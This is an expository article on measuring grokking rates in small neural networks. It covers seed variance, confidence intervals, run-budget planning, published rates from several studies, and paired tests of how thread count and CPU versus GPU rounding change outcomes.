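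Even with less noisy measurements, small groups of seeds can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The groups appeared to differ significantly (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds had changed. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer noted that every deep reinforcement learning paper reviewed in the 2017 study used five seeds or fewer. In their own example, they compared two "algorithms" using five seeds each and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although both had the same true performance.

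A non-significant difference does not show that two settings are equally good. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examines an earlier comparison of two training methods, with two runs each, whose scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the methods had been identical, two runs each would have had only about a 3% chance of showing that the true difference was below 0.01. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken 12 runs each. Comparing grok rates takes more runs. If two settings both grok half the time, showing that their rates differ by less than 10 percentage points takes about 430 runs per setting.

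Knopov and Shvai also studied experiments that use a small pilot to plan the main study. The pilot may underestimate the variation between runs, which makes the main study too small. Planning with an upper confidence limit on the variance greatly reduced this problem. For grok-rates, planning can use the maximum variance of 0.25, which doesn't require a pilot. The main study should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would matter, because a striking difference in a pilot is often partly luck.

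### Spending a fixed computing budget

Few experimenters can do hundreds of runs at every setting. It is usually better to start with a coarse sweep to find where the grok-rate changes, then use most of the runs there. For example, dividing 200 runs evenly among eight levels of coverage gives 25 runs per level and an uncertainty of about ±18 percentage points when the grok-rate is near 50%. A sweep with five seeds per level uses only 40 runs. The other 160 can go to the two most interesting levels, which reduces the uncertainty there to about ±11 points.

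Five seeds are a reasonable minimum for such a sweep. The Wilson upper limit for 0 out of 5 is 43% and the lower limit for 5 out of 5 is 57%, so the intervals don't overlap. With three seeds, the limits are 56% and 44%, and the intervals do overlap. A small pilot may not give a reliable comparison between tasks. In Ootani's first sweep, two tasks at 20% coverage had grok-rates of 3 out of 5 and 0 out of 3, which suggested a large difference, but with ten seeds each, the rates were 4 out of 10 and 3 out of 10.

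If the experimenter chose a setting because of its results in the sweep, the final estimate should use only the new runs. A setting that looked unusually good with five seeds was probably lucky, and including those seeds would bias the estimate.

The experimenter also has to choose between more seeds and longer runs. Ten million training steps allow 200 runs of 50,000 steps or 50 runs of 200,000. Near p = 0.5, the uncertainty is ±7 percentage points with 200 runs and ±13 with 50. But the shorter runs only measure the probability of grokking within 50,000 steps, so adding more of them can't show how often grokking happens later.

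A compromise is to train all networks for the smaller number of steps, then continue training a random selection of those that have not grokked. Selecting them at random keeps the Kaplan–Meier estimate valid. Successful runs can also end early to save computing time, once they have run long enough to check that generalisation lasts.

The experimenter should also decide in advance when to stop adding seeds. Someone who compares two settings after every batch, and stops as soon as the difference is significant, gets more than one chance at a false positive. Five evenly spaced checks raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Testing many settings against a baseline also raises the chance of a false positive. Colas and colleagues describe a correction that divides the significance level by the number of tests. With eight tests, the threshold for each falls from 0.05 to 0.00625.

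### When one grokked network is enough

Some researchers only need one grokked network, for example to study how it computes its answers. They can restart training with new seeds until a run succeeds. The probability of at least one success in k independent runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.25, 10 runs give a 94.4% chance of at least one success, and 11 runs give 95.8%. When runs are done one at a time, the first success takes four runs on average.

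Uncertainty about p makes the number of runs needed uncertain too. If the estimate comes from 74 successes in 300 runs, the Wilson limits give a range of 9 to 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If it comes from 2 successes in 10, the range is 5 to 52. Restarts also need to change whatever determines the outcome. If that is the data split, new initial weights alone will not help.

The number of runs it takes to get one success is a poor basis for estimating the grok-rate. If the true probability is 25%, a researcher who stops at the first success and reports one success out of k runs will report 46% on average, because a success on the first run gives an estimate of 100% and a success on the second gives 50%.

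Restarting sooner can save time if some runs would otherwise take extremely long or never grok. If each attempt ends after b steps at the latest, the expected total number of steps until the first success is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(T_\tau, b)]}{\Pr(T_\tau \le b)},$$

the average cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. In one experiment by Truong and colleagues on spectral entropy, five seeds grokked after 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500 steps. Letting every run finish costs 14,260 steps on average. Restarting after 12,300 steps avoids the one slow run but costs almost the same, about 14,275 steps, because one attempt in five fails. Restarting after 11,300 steps nearly doubles the cost to 27,200. Five runs are too few to choose a cut-off reliably, but they show that giving up slightly too early can be much more expensive than waiting for a slow run.

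Keeping the best of several runs makes sense only if some runs are truly better than others. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2024) trained an image classifier 60,000 times and split its test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so their apparent advantage was almost entirely luck. But when Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-large, the runs did differ in quality, which supports training it several times and keeping the best result.

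A network that grokks a large arithmetic table clearly belongs with the second case, since its accuracy rises from near chance to near 100% on thousands of unseen cells. With a small test set and a low threshold, a network is more likely to pass by luck. A network with an even chance of getting each of 20 test cells right will get at least 14 right about 6% of the time, and among 11 such networks there is a 48% chance that at least one will. Setting aside some cells before training, and using them only to test the chosen network, guards against mistaking a lucky score for generalization.

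## Grokking rates measured so far

Few experimenters have trained enough networks at one setting to measure a grokking rate precisely. Those experiments mostly used small networks and modular arithmetic, and their results range from no runs grokking to all 120 of 120. Much of that range comes from differences in the settings, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the task, the training conditions and what the seed varied.

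### Coverage and weight decay in a very small transformer

Ootani measured how the grok-rate of a transformer with 11,856 parameters depends on its training conditions. All runs started from the same pretrained weights, and results might vary more across networks that start from different random weights.

One task was to compute ab + cd mod 10 from four digits, which has 10,000 possible inputs. In a first sweep with five seeds per coverage level, no run grokked at 10% coverage, three did at 20% and all five did at 40%. With ten seeds per level, none grokked at about 8% coverage, four did at 20% and all ten did at 30%. The grokking rate rises from low to high somewhere between 8% and 30% coverage, an almost fourfold range.

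The modulus mattered more than the form of the expression. At 20% coverage with modulus 8, all ten runs grokked for both ab + cd and (a + b)(c + d). With modulus 10, only four of ten runs grokked for the first expression and three of ten for the second. Ootani concludes that the coverage a network needs depends mainly on the number of possible answers. A task with three inputs, ab + c, mostly fits this pattern. At 60% coverage, every run grokked for moduli up to 8, but only 50% did for modulus 9 and 30% for modulus 10. The results at 30% coverage did not fit, because none of the ten runs grokked for modulus 5 but all ten did for modulus 6. Ootani attributes this to extra structure in the inputs, which arises because 5 divides 10, the number of digits.

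Coverage also explains why two specialist networks succeeded where a single network failed with the same number of examples. With 160 training examples, a single network never grokked ab + cd mod 10 in ten runs. Ootani then split 160 examples equally between two specialists, one for multiplication and one for addition. Together they passed the 70% threshold in four of ten runs at a weight decay of 0.01, and in all ten at 0.1. The 160 examples cover only 1.6% of the full task, but 80 examples cover 80% of each specialist's table. Not all of these successes were cases of grokking, because many of the addition specialists had memorised their training sums. In one run, the two specialists together got 97% of answers right when the final addition was one of those training sums, but only 10% when it was not.

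For plain addition mod 10 at 80% coverage, the grok-rate rose from 20% without weight decay to 90% at a decay of 0.1, then fell to zero at 1.0. The rate reported for a decay of 0.01 is 27%, which is impossible with ten seeds but would fit eight successes in 30 runs. It also matches a larger experiment in the same paper, where 81 of 300 runs grokked at that decay. Those 300 runs used four processor threads, and the same seeds run with one thread gave 74 successes.

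The 90% figure is uncertain too, because according to a caption in the paper, all ten seeds grokked at a decay of 0.1. In a larger sample at that decay, 86 of 100 runs grokked (95% interval 78% to 91%). At 0.01, 74 of 300 did (20% to 30%), so the increase between these two decays is far too large to be chance. It is unclear whether a decay of 0.01 is any better than none, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 51%.

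### How much grokking times vary

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on addition mod 113 and division mod 97. The experiment covered 384 combinations of width, coverage, learning rate and weight decay, with one seed each. Training diverged in 28 runs, and 297 of the other 356 (83%) reached 95% held-out accuracy within 150,000 steps. That rate is an average over very different settings, so it isn't the grokking probability of any one of them. Nearly all runs grokked at a weight decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Changing the accuracy threshold made little difference, as 301 runs reached 85% and 287 reached 99%.

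Kataria then repeated ten of the combinations with five initialisations each. The coefficient of variation of grokking time (the standard deviation divided by the mean) had a median of 8%. The paper's text gives a maximum of 18%, for a combination near the boundary with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001. However, the paper's table of the ten combinations has no entry with those settings, and its largest coefficient of variation is 68%.

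The 68% comes from the combination of a weight decay of 3 and 97% coverage, where four of the five seeds grokked, after 350 steps on average. The reported times suggest that Kataria checked accuracy only every 100 steps, so a difference of a few checks produces a large percentage. The fifth seed's failure to grok is harder to dismiss, because it occurred far from the low-decay boundary, at a setting where the overall results suggest that grokking is almost certain.

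According to Kataria, initialisation accounts for only 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time. The share is small partly because the settings varied so much that the delay between memorising and generalising ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. Truong and colleagues, in their work on spectral entropy, fitted a curve to the timing of grokking that left 46% of the variance unexplained. They attribute the remainder to differences between seeds and to architectural features that the curve ignores. A share of variance measured in one set of experiments does not carry over to another.

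A better comparison is the variation within a single setting, which *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 20% for the delay after memorisation. The paper derives a formula that predicts this delay from the learning rate, the weight decay and how far the weight norm has to fall. On 26 runs not used to calibrate it, the formula was off by 17.7% on average, which is about as accurate as a formula that ignores the seed could be.

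The same paper includes a small experiment on what grokking requires. After memorisation, the researchers either held the weight norm constant or switched off weight decay. None of the six modified runs grokked, but all three unmodified runs did. If the interventions had no effect, there would be a 1 in 84 chance of all three successes falling in the unmodified group. The Wilson interval for zero out of six extends to 39%, so the interventions may reduce the probability of grokking without eliminating it.

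### Small variations in time and uncertain outcomes

Grokking times that vary by only 8% or 18% are compatible with grok-rates near 50%, partly because the variation is calculated only from the runs that grokked. If half the runs at a setting never grok and the rest all grok at about the same step, the grok-rate is 50% and the variation in time is small.

The training budget can have a similar effect even if every run would eventually grok. Suppose grokking times at a setting follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18% of the mean, and the budget is 150,000 steps. The grok-rate then lies between 10% and 90% only if the mean time is between about 122,000 and 195,000 steps. Almost all runs grok within the budget if the mean is shorter than that, and almost none do if it is longer.

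Kataria's results suggest that this band is narrow. In the fitted formula, grokking time is proportional to weight decay to the power −0.64 and to coverage to the power −2.04. Crossing the band would therefore take roughly doubling the weight decay, or increasing coverage by 26%, for example from 30% to 38%. Kataria's weight decays are spaced by factors of about three, so the whole band could lie between two neighbouring values, and a coarse sweep would then show a sudden switch from failure to success.

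### Fast and slow paths

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113 with 40 seeds in an earlier study of seed effects, *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. They recorded 14 statistics of the weights throughout training, such as the weight norm, and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. This model assigns each moment of training to one of a few hidden states and estimates how likely the network is to move between states.

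All 40 networks ended in the same low-loss state, but they left the initial state in three different ways:

| First transition | Runs | Mean epochs to 90% held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the final state | 2 | 1,810 |
| To a common intermediate state | 34 | 2,950 |
| To a rarer intermediate state | 4 | 5,450 |

The fastest group had a moderate early drop in the weight norm, while the middle group had a smaller drop and the slowest group a larger one. The differences between the three groups' averages alone imply a coefficient of variation of about 26%, higher than Kataria's median of 8%. All 40 networks eventually generalised, but with a budget of 4,000 epochs, the slowest group would probably have counted as failures.

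The three groups may not be distinct, because a hidden Markov model divides training into separate states even if the changes are gradual. Two of the groups are also very small. But the sensitivity to the seed clearly depends on the training method. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, and used smaller batches, the networks generalised about 30 times faster and all followed the same path.

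A standard image-recognition network showed little sensitivity to the seed until the researchers removed its normalisation and the shortcut connections between its layers. Some runs then stalled for thousands of steps before improving, so large differences between seeds are not limited to arithmetic.

### Settings where almost every run succeeds

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, each with new initial weights and a new data split. Their optimiser takes steps of a fixed length, however small the gradient. All 20 networks reached 90% held-out accuracy, between updates 9,631 and 11,665, so the slowest took only 21% longer than the fastest.

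They also trained networks with three, four and five hidden layers, using 40 seeds for each depth. All 120 finished with perfect held-out accuracy. The three depths shared the same 40 seeds, so the 120 runs are not independent. For a single depth, 40 successes in 40 runs give an interval of 91% to 100% for the success rate. With two hidden layers, 39 of 40 runs ended at 99% accuracy or higher.

The researchers had tuned the settings on earlier runs, so these rates do not show how often an arbitrary setting would work. After further tuning, 155 of 160 networks at moduli 47 and 61 met a stricter criterion, which required a final accuracy of at least 99% and most of the improvement to occur within a particular period of training. Two of the five failures had reached 96% and 97% accuracy when their training budget ran out, and may just have needed more time.

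A transformer with two blocks was less stable. All ten runs reached 99% held-out accuracy, but the networks later began to misclassify some of their training examples, and held-out accuracy fell. Six runs ended below 99%. The grok-rate is ten out of ten if we count every run that reached 99%, but four out of ten if we count only those that finished at or above it.

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) studied grokking outside arithmetic in *Grokking vs. Learning*. They trained image-recognition networks on the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism. Each image is a 16 × 16 grid of spins that point up or down, and the network has to classify the system's phase as ordered or disordered. They produced grokking by multiplying the initial weights by a constant, and counted a run as grokking only if the delay after fitting the training data was longer than the fitting itself.

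They used ten seeds for each value of the constant. At the higher values, nine of the ten grokked and one seed repeatedly failed. The researchers describe the seeds as random initialisations, and batch order could not have caused the difference because each batch contained all 300 training images. If a seed gives the same random numbers at every value of the constant, the repeated failures come from a single unlucky draw and are not independent evidence about the failure rate. The interval for the grokking rate would then be 60% to 98%, as wide as for a single set of ten runs. For modular addition, Manning-Coe and colleagues used five seeds per setting, and all reached 100% accuracy.

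### When the training data fit two rules

Chance can also decide which rule a network learns. In one experiment, researchers used two different multiplication tables for the same 120 elements, one of which describes how permutations of five objects combine. The tables agree in 55% of their cells. The researchers trained 100 networks on exactly those cells, so the training data favoured neither table. Only the initial weights differed between runs.

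About 4% of the networks learned the first table in full, 6% learned the second and 90% learned neither. With 100 runs, the difference between 4% and 6% could easily be due to chance. A larger experiment with two 24-element tables did show a preference. Of 10,000 networks, 6.5% learned one table, 0.5% the other and 93% neither. For a pair of 96-element tables, the networks only ever learned one of the two.

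When the researchers trained on a random 60% of the cells where the 120-element tables agree, every network correctly filled in the rest of those cells. The low success rates therefore do not mean that most of these networks were unable to generalise. The networks failed only on cells that the training data did not determine, so a grok-rate also depends on which answers the experimenter counts as correct. In the experiment with 100 networks, it is 4% for the first table, 6% for the second and 10% for either.

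The researchers also tested when a network settles on a rule by making small random changes to its weights at different points in training. The outcome became stable some time after training began, but well before it showed in held-out accuracy. When networks that had already grokked one table continued training on the ambiguous cells alone, 7% partly lost their solution.

Language models can split in the same way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to turn English statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The examples fit both a rule based on grammatical structure and a simpler one based on word order. With six layers, most seeds followed the grammatical rule on every test sentence, while some never did. With three layers, most seeds scored around 70%, so results do not always fall into two clear groups, even when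 the data allow two rules.

### Two clusters of outcomes

Zhao and colleagues wanted to explain why some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly as the models get larger. They trained transformers on addition with 200 seeds for each model size, and on a counting task with 250, and tested them on longer sequences than those in training. At many sizes, the models formed a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster. The researchers compared final results and did not measure a delay, so this is not grokking in the strict sense.

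For addition, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly increased gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once the successful cluster became the larger one. An experimenter who ran one seed per size could easily mistake this gradual change in probability for a sharp threshold. There was also a real threshold at a smaller size, since models with one layer never succeeded and a clearly successful cluster appeared at three layers.

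A similar split occurred in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues reset its final layers and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero because the model did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still had this problem, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around that level or higher.

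Every run may clearly grok or clearly fail even when the two outcomes are equally likely, so two clusters of accuracy do not imply that the probability of grokking is near 0 or 1.

### The measured rates side by side

The table lists the main rates for individual settings, with 95% Wilson intervals. It also includes Opus and Lu's 16 networks, which all trained on the same set of sums.

| Source | Task and setting | What the seed varied | Runs that grokked | Interval |
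|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ootani | ab + cd mod 10, 20% coverage | Training examples, batch order | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Ootani | ab + cd mod 10, 30% coverage | Training examples, batch order | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| Ootani | a + b mod 10, no weight decay | Data split, batch order | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Ootani | a + b mod 10, weight decay 0.01 | Data split, batch order | 74 of 300 | 20–30% |
| Ootani | a + b mod 10, weight decay 0.1 | Data split, batch order | 86 of 100 | 78–91% |
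| Ootani | a + b mod 10, weight decay 1.0 | Data split, batch order | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Opus and Lu | Sums, one fixed training set | Initial weights | 11 of 16 | 44–86% |
| Kataria | Division mod 97, weight decay 3 | Initial weights | 4 of 5 | 38–96% |
| Hu and colleagues | Addition mod 113 | Initial weights, data order | 40 of 40 | 91–100% |
| Kumar and Sankaranarayanan | Addition mod 31, one hidden layer | Initial weights, data split | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
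| Manning-Coe and colleagues | Ising model, large initial weights | Initial weights | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Two-table experiment | 120 elements, either table | Initial weights | 10 of 100 | 6–17% |
| Two-table experiment | 24 elements, either table | Initial weights | About 700 of 10,000 | 6.5–7.5% |

The rows use different definitions of success and different budgets, so they can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty. For example, Ootani used a threshold of 70% accuracy, while both Hu and colleagues and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used 90% for the results shown here.

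### Are most rates close to 0 or 1?

The largest collection of repeated runs suggests that grokking rates are often extreme, but exceptions are common. In Song and Ye's experiment on division, all ten seeds showed delayed generalisation in 1,102 of the 1,736 combinations of network size and prime. These account for 11,020 of the 13,407 delayed runs. The other 2,387 must come from combinations where at most nine seeds showed a delay, so at least 266 combinations (15% of the total) had mixed results. Almost all of these networks eventually generalised, so chance mainly affected whether generalisation was delayed rather than whether it happened.

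Intermediate rates can occur across a wide range of settings. In Ootani's weight-decay experiment, the observed rate stays between 20% and 90% for weight decay from 0 to 0.1. The samples of 300 and 100 runs are large enough to rule out small-sample noise as the only explanation, although the small test set and low threshold may contribute. In the two-table experiment, most runs fail, but the rate is still well above zero. An experimenter who ran only five seeds at the 120-element setting would have a 59% chance of seeing no successes.

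Studies with five seeds tend to make grokking rates look more extreme than they are. If the probability of grokking is 90%, there is a 59% chance that all five runs grok. Even if the probabilities at different settings were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of five-seed experiments and half of three-seed experiments would end with all successes or all failures.

Ootani's first coverage sweep had 13 combinations of task and coverage, ten with three seeds and three with five. In 11 of them, all seeds had the same outcome, compared with about six expected if the probabilities of grokking were spread evenly between 0 and 1. This suggests that most of the true rates were close to 0 or 1. But the result depends on which coverage levels the experimenter chose, because levels far from the transition almost always give unanimous results.

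Measuring the width of a transition takes more runs at its edges. To show that the grokking probability rises from below 10% to above 90% between two levels of coverage, an experimenter would need at least 35 runs at each level. That number would be enough only if no run grokked at the lower level and every run grokked at the higher one.

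## Comparing two settings when rounding error can change the outcome

If a network has a 25% probability of grokking at each of two learning rates, one run at each rate will give different outcomes 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). An experimenter who compares only one run of each could therefore mistake chance variation for an effect of the learning rate.

Running both settings with the same seed does not fully isolate the effect of the setting, even though the runs then share their initial weights, data split and batch order. Ootani found that about one seed in six switched between success and failure when only the rounding of sums changed.

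### Why the order of additions matters

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00. Adding the last number gives 1.004 again, so the total is also rounded to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *CertiSum* (2026), a paper on making training runs match exactly across machines, gives the standard formula for one addition:

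$$\mathrm{fl}(a+b) = (a+b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u.$$

Here fl(a + b) is the rounded result, δ is its relative error, and u is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 0.00000006. Because δ depends on a and b, adding the same terms in a different order produces different errors.

The number of processor threads can change the order in which terms are added, because each thread may add up only some of them. Intel (2025) therefore tells users of its mathematics library to fix the number of threads if they want reproducible results. Ootani's CPU experiments used that library.

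### How a rounding difference grows

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier twice, with one initial weight differing by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. The same kind of change didn't alter any test predictions in linear models, but the results varied once they added one hidden layer.

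The rounding difference led to a different network, but at the end of training the two image classifiers again had almost the same accuracy, 90.0% and 90.1%. Over 100 runs, one-bit changes produced a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points in final accuracy, compared with 0.26 when every source of randomness varied. Near the boundary of grokking, however, two diverging runs can end with very different accuracies.

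Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when networks are most sensitive to small changes. They made two copies of a network, changed one slightly and trained both in exactly the same way. Changing a single weight at the start of training reliably led to a different solution. Small changes made after 0.5% of training had much less effect. The distance between the copies grew over time, but not exponentially. Adam and weight decay, which most grokking experiments use, made the networks more sensitive.

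Changing the order of additions can introduce new rounding errors at every training step, not just early on, and the later errors can matter too. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the randomness differ. The final accuracies varied almost as much as when the randomness differed from the start.

### The thread and device experiments

Ootani trained the small pretrained transformer on addition mod 10, using the same 300 seeds with one, four and sixteen CPU threads. The weight decay was 0.01, and the threshold for success was again 70%.

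Four and sixteen threads gave identical results for every seed. Ootani also compared the final weights for one seed, and every weight matched to the last bit. The network is apparently so small that the library doesn't divide its operations among more than four threads. The identical results also make it unlikely that other uncontrolled randomness caused the differences between one and four threads.

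74 seeds grokked with one thread and 81 with four. But the outcome changed for 49 seeds, of which 21 grokked only with one thread and 28 only with four. Seed 57 fell from 80% accuracy to zero, while seed 132 rose from 25% to 100%. On average, a seed's best accuracy changed by 17 percentage points.

A second experiment compared a CPU with a GPU on 100 seeds, at a weight decay of 0.1. Ootani switched off TF32, a GPU mode that rounds numbers more coarsely, so that both devices worked at full 32-bit precision. On the CPU 86 seeds grokked, and on the GPU 85 did, but 19 seeds changed outcome. The totals determine the full breakdown:

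| Outcome for the same seed | One thread (A) and four threads (B) | CPU (A) and GPU (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Grokked under both | 53 | 76 |
| Grokked only under A | 21 | 10 |
| Grokked only under B | 28 | 9 |
| Grokked under neither | 198 | 5 |
| Total seeds | 300 | 100 |

A similar share of seeds changed outcome in the thread experiment (16%) and the device experiment (19%), but the seed had much more influence in the thread experiment. If the seed had made no difference, about 115 of the 300 seeds in the thread experiment would have changed outcome, more than twice the actual number. In the device experiment, about 25 of the 100 would have changed, not far above the actual 19. GPU results can also vary between repeated runs, so some of those 19 changes might have occurred between two runs on the same GPU.

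Some seeds changed outcome because of small differences near the threshold. With only about 20 test cells, one more correct answer can be enough. When Ootani recounted at thresholds of 60%, 70% and 80%, the number of changed seeds ranged from 45 to 62 out of 300 in the thread experiment and from 8 to 23 out of 100 in the device experiment. The thread result depends little on the threshold, but the 19% figure for devices could have been less than half as large with a different threshold.

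### McNemar's test

Judging whether one setting is better requires knowing which way the seeds changed, not just how many changed. McNemar's test uses only the changed seeds, because seeds with the same outcome under both settings favour neither. If the two settings have the same grokking probability, each change is equally likely to go either way.

In the thread experiment, 49 tosses came out 21 to 28. The exact test adds up the probabilities of 21 or fewer heads and doubles the result to cover both directions:

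$$p = 2\sum_{x=0}^{21} \binom{49}{x}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{49} = 0.39.$$

A split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time by chance, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the thread count affects the grok-rate. The device experiment split 10 to 9, which gives a p-value of 1.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact test is too conservative. They calculated its false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, and it averaged only 2.0% at a nominal 5% level. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5% in these scenarios.

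For the thread experiment, the mid-p value is 0.39 − 0.07 = 0.32, which leads to the same conclusion as the exact p-value. The choice between them matters more when few seeds change. If five seeds change and all favour the same setting, the exact p-value is 0.063 and the mid-p value is 0.031.

### An interval for the difference

The experimenter should also report an interval for the difference, to show how large an effect the data still allow. Let b be the number of seeds that grokked only under A, c the number that grokked only under B, and n the total number of seeds. The estimated difference is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

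$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

For the thread experiment, the difference is 7/300, or 2.3 percentage points in favour of four threads. The standard error is also 2.3 points, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from −2.2 to +6.9 points.

This simple formula is unreliable for small experiments. In *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, Newcombe (1998) tested it on 9,100 combinations of true rates and sample sizes of 10 to 100 pairs. The formula's 95% intervals contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average.

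A better method combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates, taking into account how strongly the paired outcomes are correlated. If a seeds grokked under both settings and d under neither, the correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

It is 0.58 for the thread experiment and 0.23 for the device experiment. The lower limit of the difference is then

$$\frac{c-b}{n} - \sqrt{L_B^2 - 2\phi L_B U_A + U_A^2},$$

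where $L_B$ is the distance from B's observed rate down to its Wilson lower limit, and $U_A$ is the distance from A's observed rate up to its Wilson upper limit. In the thread experiment, these distances are 4.7 and 5.2 points. The square root comes to 4.6, so the lower limit is 2.3 − 4.6, or about −2.2 points with unrounded figures. The upper limit adds the same kind of square root, with $U_B$ and $L_A$ instead, and comes to +6.9.

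With 300 seeds, the two methods agree to one decimal place. For small experiments, Newcombe also tested a version that subtracts n/2 from the numerator of φ when the numerator is positive, stopping at zero. Its coverage never dropped below 90%, while the uncorrected version's coverage fell as low as 64%.

Ootani concludes that the thread count shifts the grok-rate by no more than a few percentage points. But the interval includes an increase of almost seven points with four threads, which would be large relative to a rate of 25%. The device experiment is less precise, and its interval runs from a grok-rate 7.8 points higher on the GPU to one 9.8 points higher on the CPU.

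### What pairing gains

Pairing makes a comparison more precise if the same seeds tend to succeed under both settings. Without the correlation term, the interval for the thread experiment would run from −4.7 to +9.3 points, about one and a half times as wide.

It can also reduce the number of runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a formula for paired comparisons that, for 80% power at the 5% level, becomes

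$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where Δ is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair. For yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$s^2 = p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) - 2\phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Distinguishing a 25% rate from a 35% rate takes about 326 runs per setting with separate seeds. Pairing the seeds reduces this to about 140 if the correlation is 0.58, or about 250 if it is 0.23.

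Most comparisons will probably save less than this. In Ootani's experiments only the rounding differed, and the correlation still fell to 0.58 and 0.23. Changing the learning rate or the weight decay alters every update by much more than a rounding error, so the outcomes will usually be even less correlated.

If the correlation is zero, pairing doesn't change the number of runs needed. It still lets you measure how much the seed matters, which you can't do if the two settings use separate seeds.

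The guide suggests estimating s from a pilot of about ten seeds, which is too few for grok-rates. If 16% of seeds change outcome, a ten-seed pilot has about a 17% chance of containing no changes, and the formula would then give zero as the number of runs needed.

Pairing also requires the seed to fix the same things under both settings. If one generator produces all the random numbers, a wider network uses more of them for its initial weights, so the same seed may produce a different data split. Summers and Dinneen avoided this kind of problem by giving each source of randomness its own seed.

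### Three findings that did not hold up

Ootani describes three early findings that looked convincing but turned out to be wrong. In one, the network seemed unable to learn a task, with no successes in ten runs, but it grokked after Ootani raised the weight decay. More seeds at the original setting would probably not have revealed this. The ten failures showed that grokking was uncommon at that weight decay, but they did not show whether the network could learn the task.

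In another early result, grokking appeared to fall from 95% to 55% when the thread count changed. In a third, it appeared to be 95% on a CPU but 45% on a GPU. Both effects disappeared in the paired experiments. Ootani calls these percentages grok-rates but also says that each result came from one seed, and a single run can only have a grok-rate of 0% or 100%. The percentages are more likely to be held-out accuracies, since 19, 11 and 9 correct answers out of 20 give exactly 95%, 55% and 45%.

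Of the 74 seeds that grokked with one thread, 21 (28%) failed to grok with four. An experimenter who repeats a successful one-thread run with four threads therefore has more than a one in four chance of mistakenly concluding that the extra threads prevent grokking.

Rerunning only the seeds that failed is even more misleading. In the device experiment, 14 seeds failed on the CPU, and 9 of them (64%) grokked on the GPU. Someone who reran only those 14 might conclude that the GPU makes grokking more likely, although the overall grok-rate was slightly lower on the GPU. A fair comparison has to run every seed under both settings, including those that succeeded the first time.

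### Larger models and other tasks

These experiments used one pretrained network with fewer than 12,000 parameters, one simple task, one CPU library and one GPU. Ootani's other tasks were also small, with a modulus of at most 10. Ootani suggests that the network can reach a generalising solution, but that the boundary between reaching it and failing is so fine that rounding determines the outcome of some runs. The changes are symmetric, which fits this idea and distinguishes them from softmax collapse, a rounding effect that consistently hinders learning.

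Larger networks might be less sensitive to rounding errors if the errors average out over many parameters, but nobody has repeated the paired grokking experiments at that scale. Starting from pretrained weights may also affect sensitivity. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are usually much more stable than randomly initialised ones, although longer pretraining made some language models less stable.

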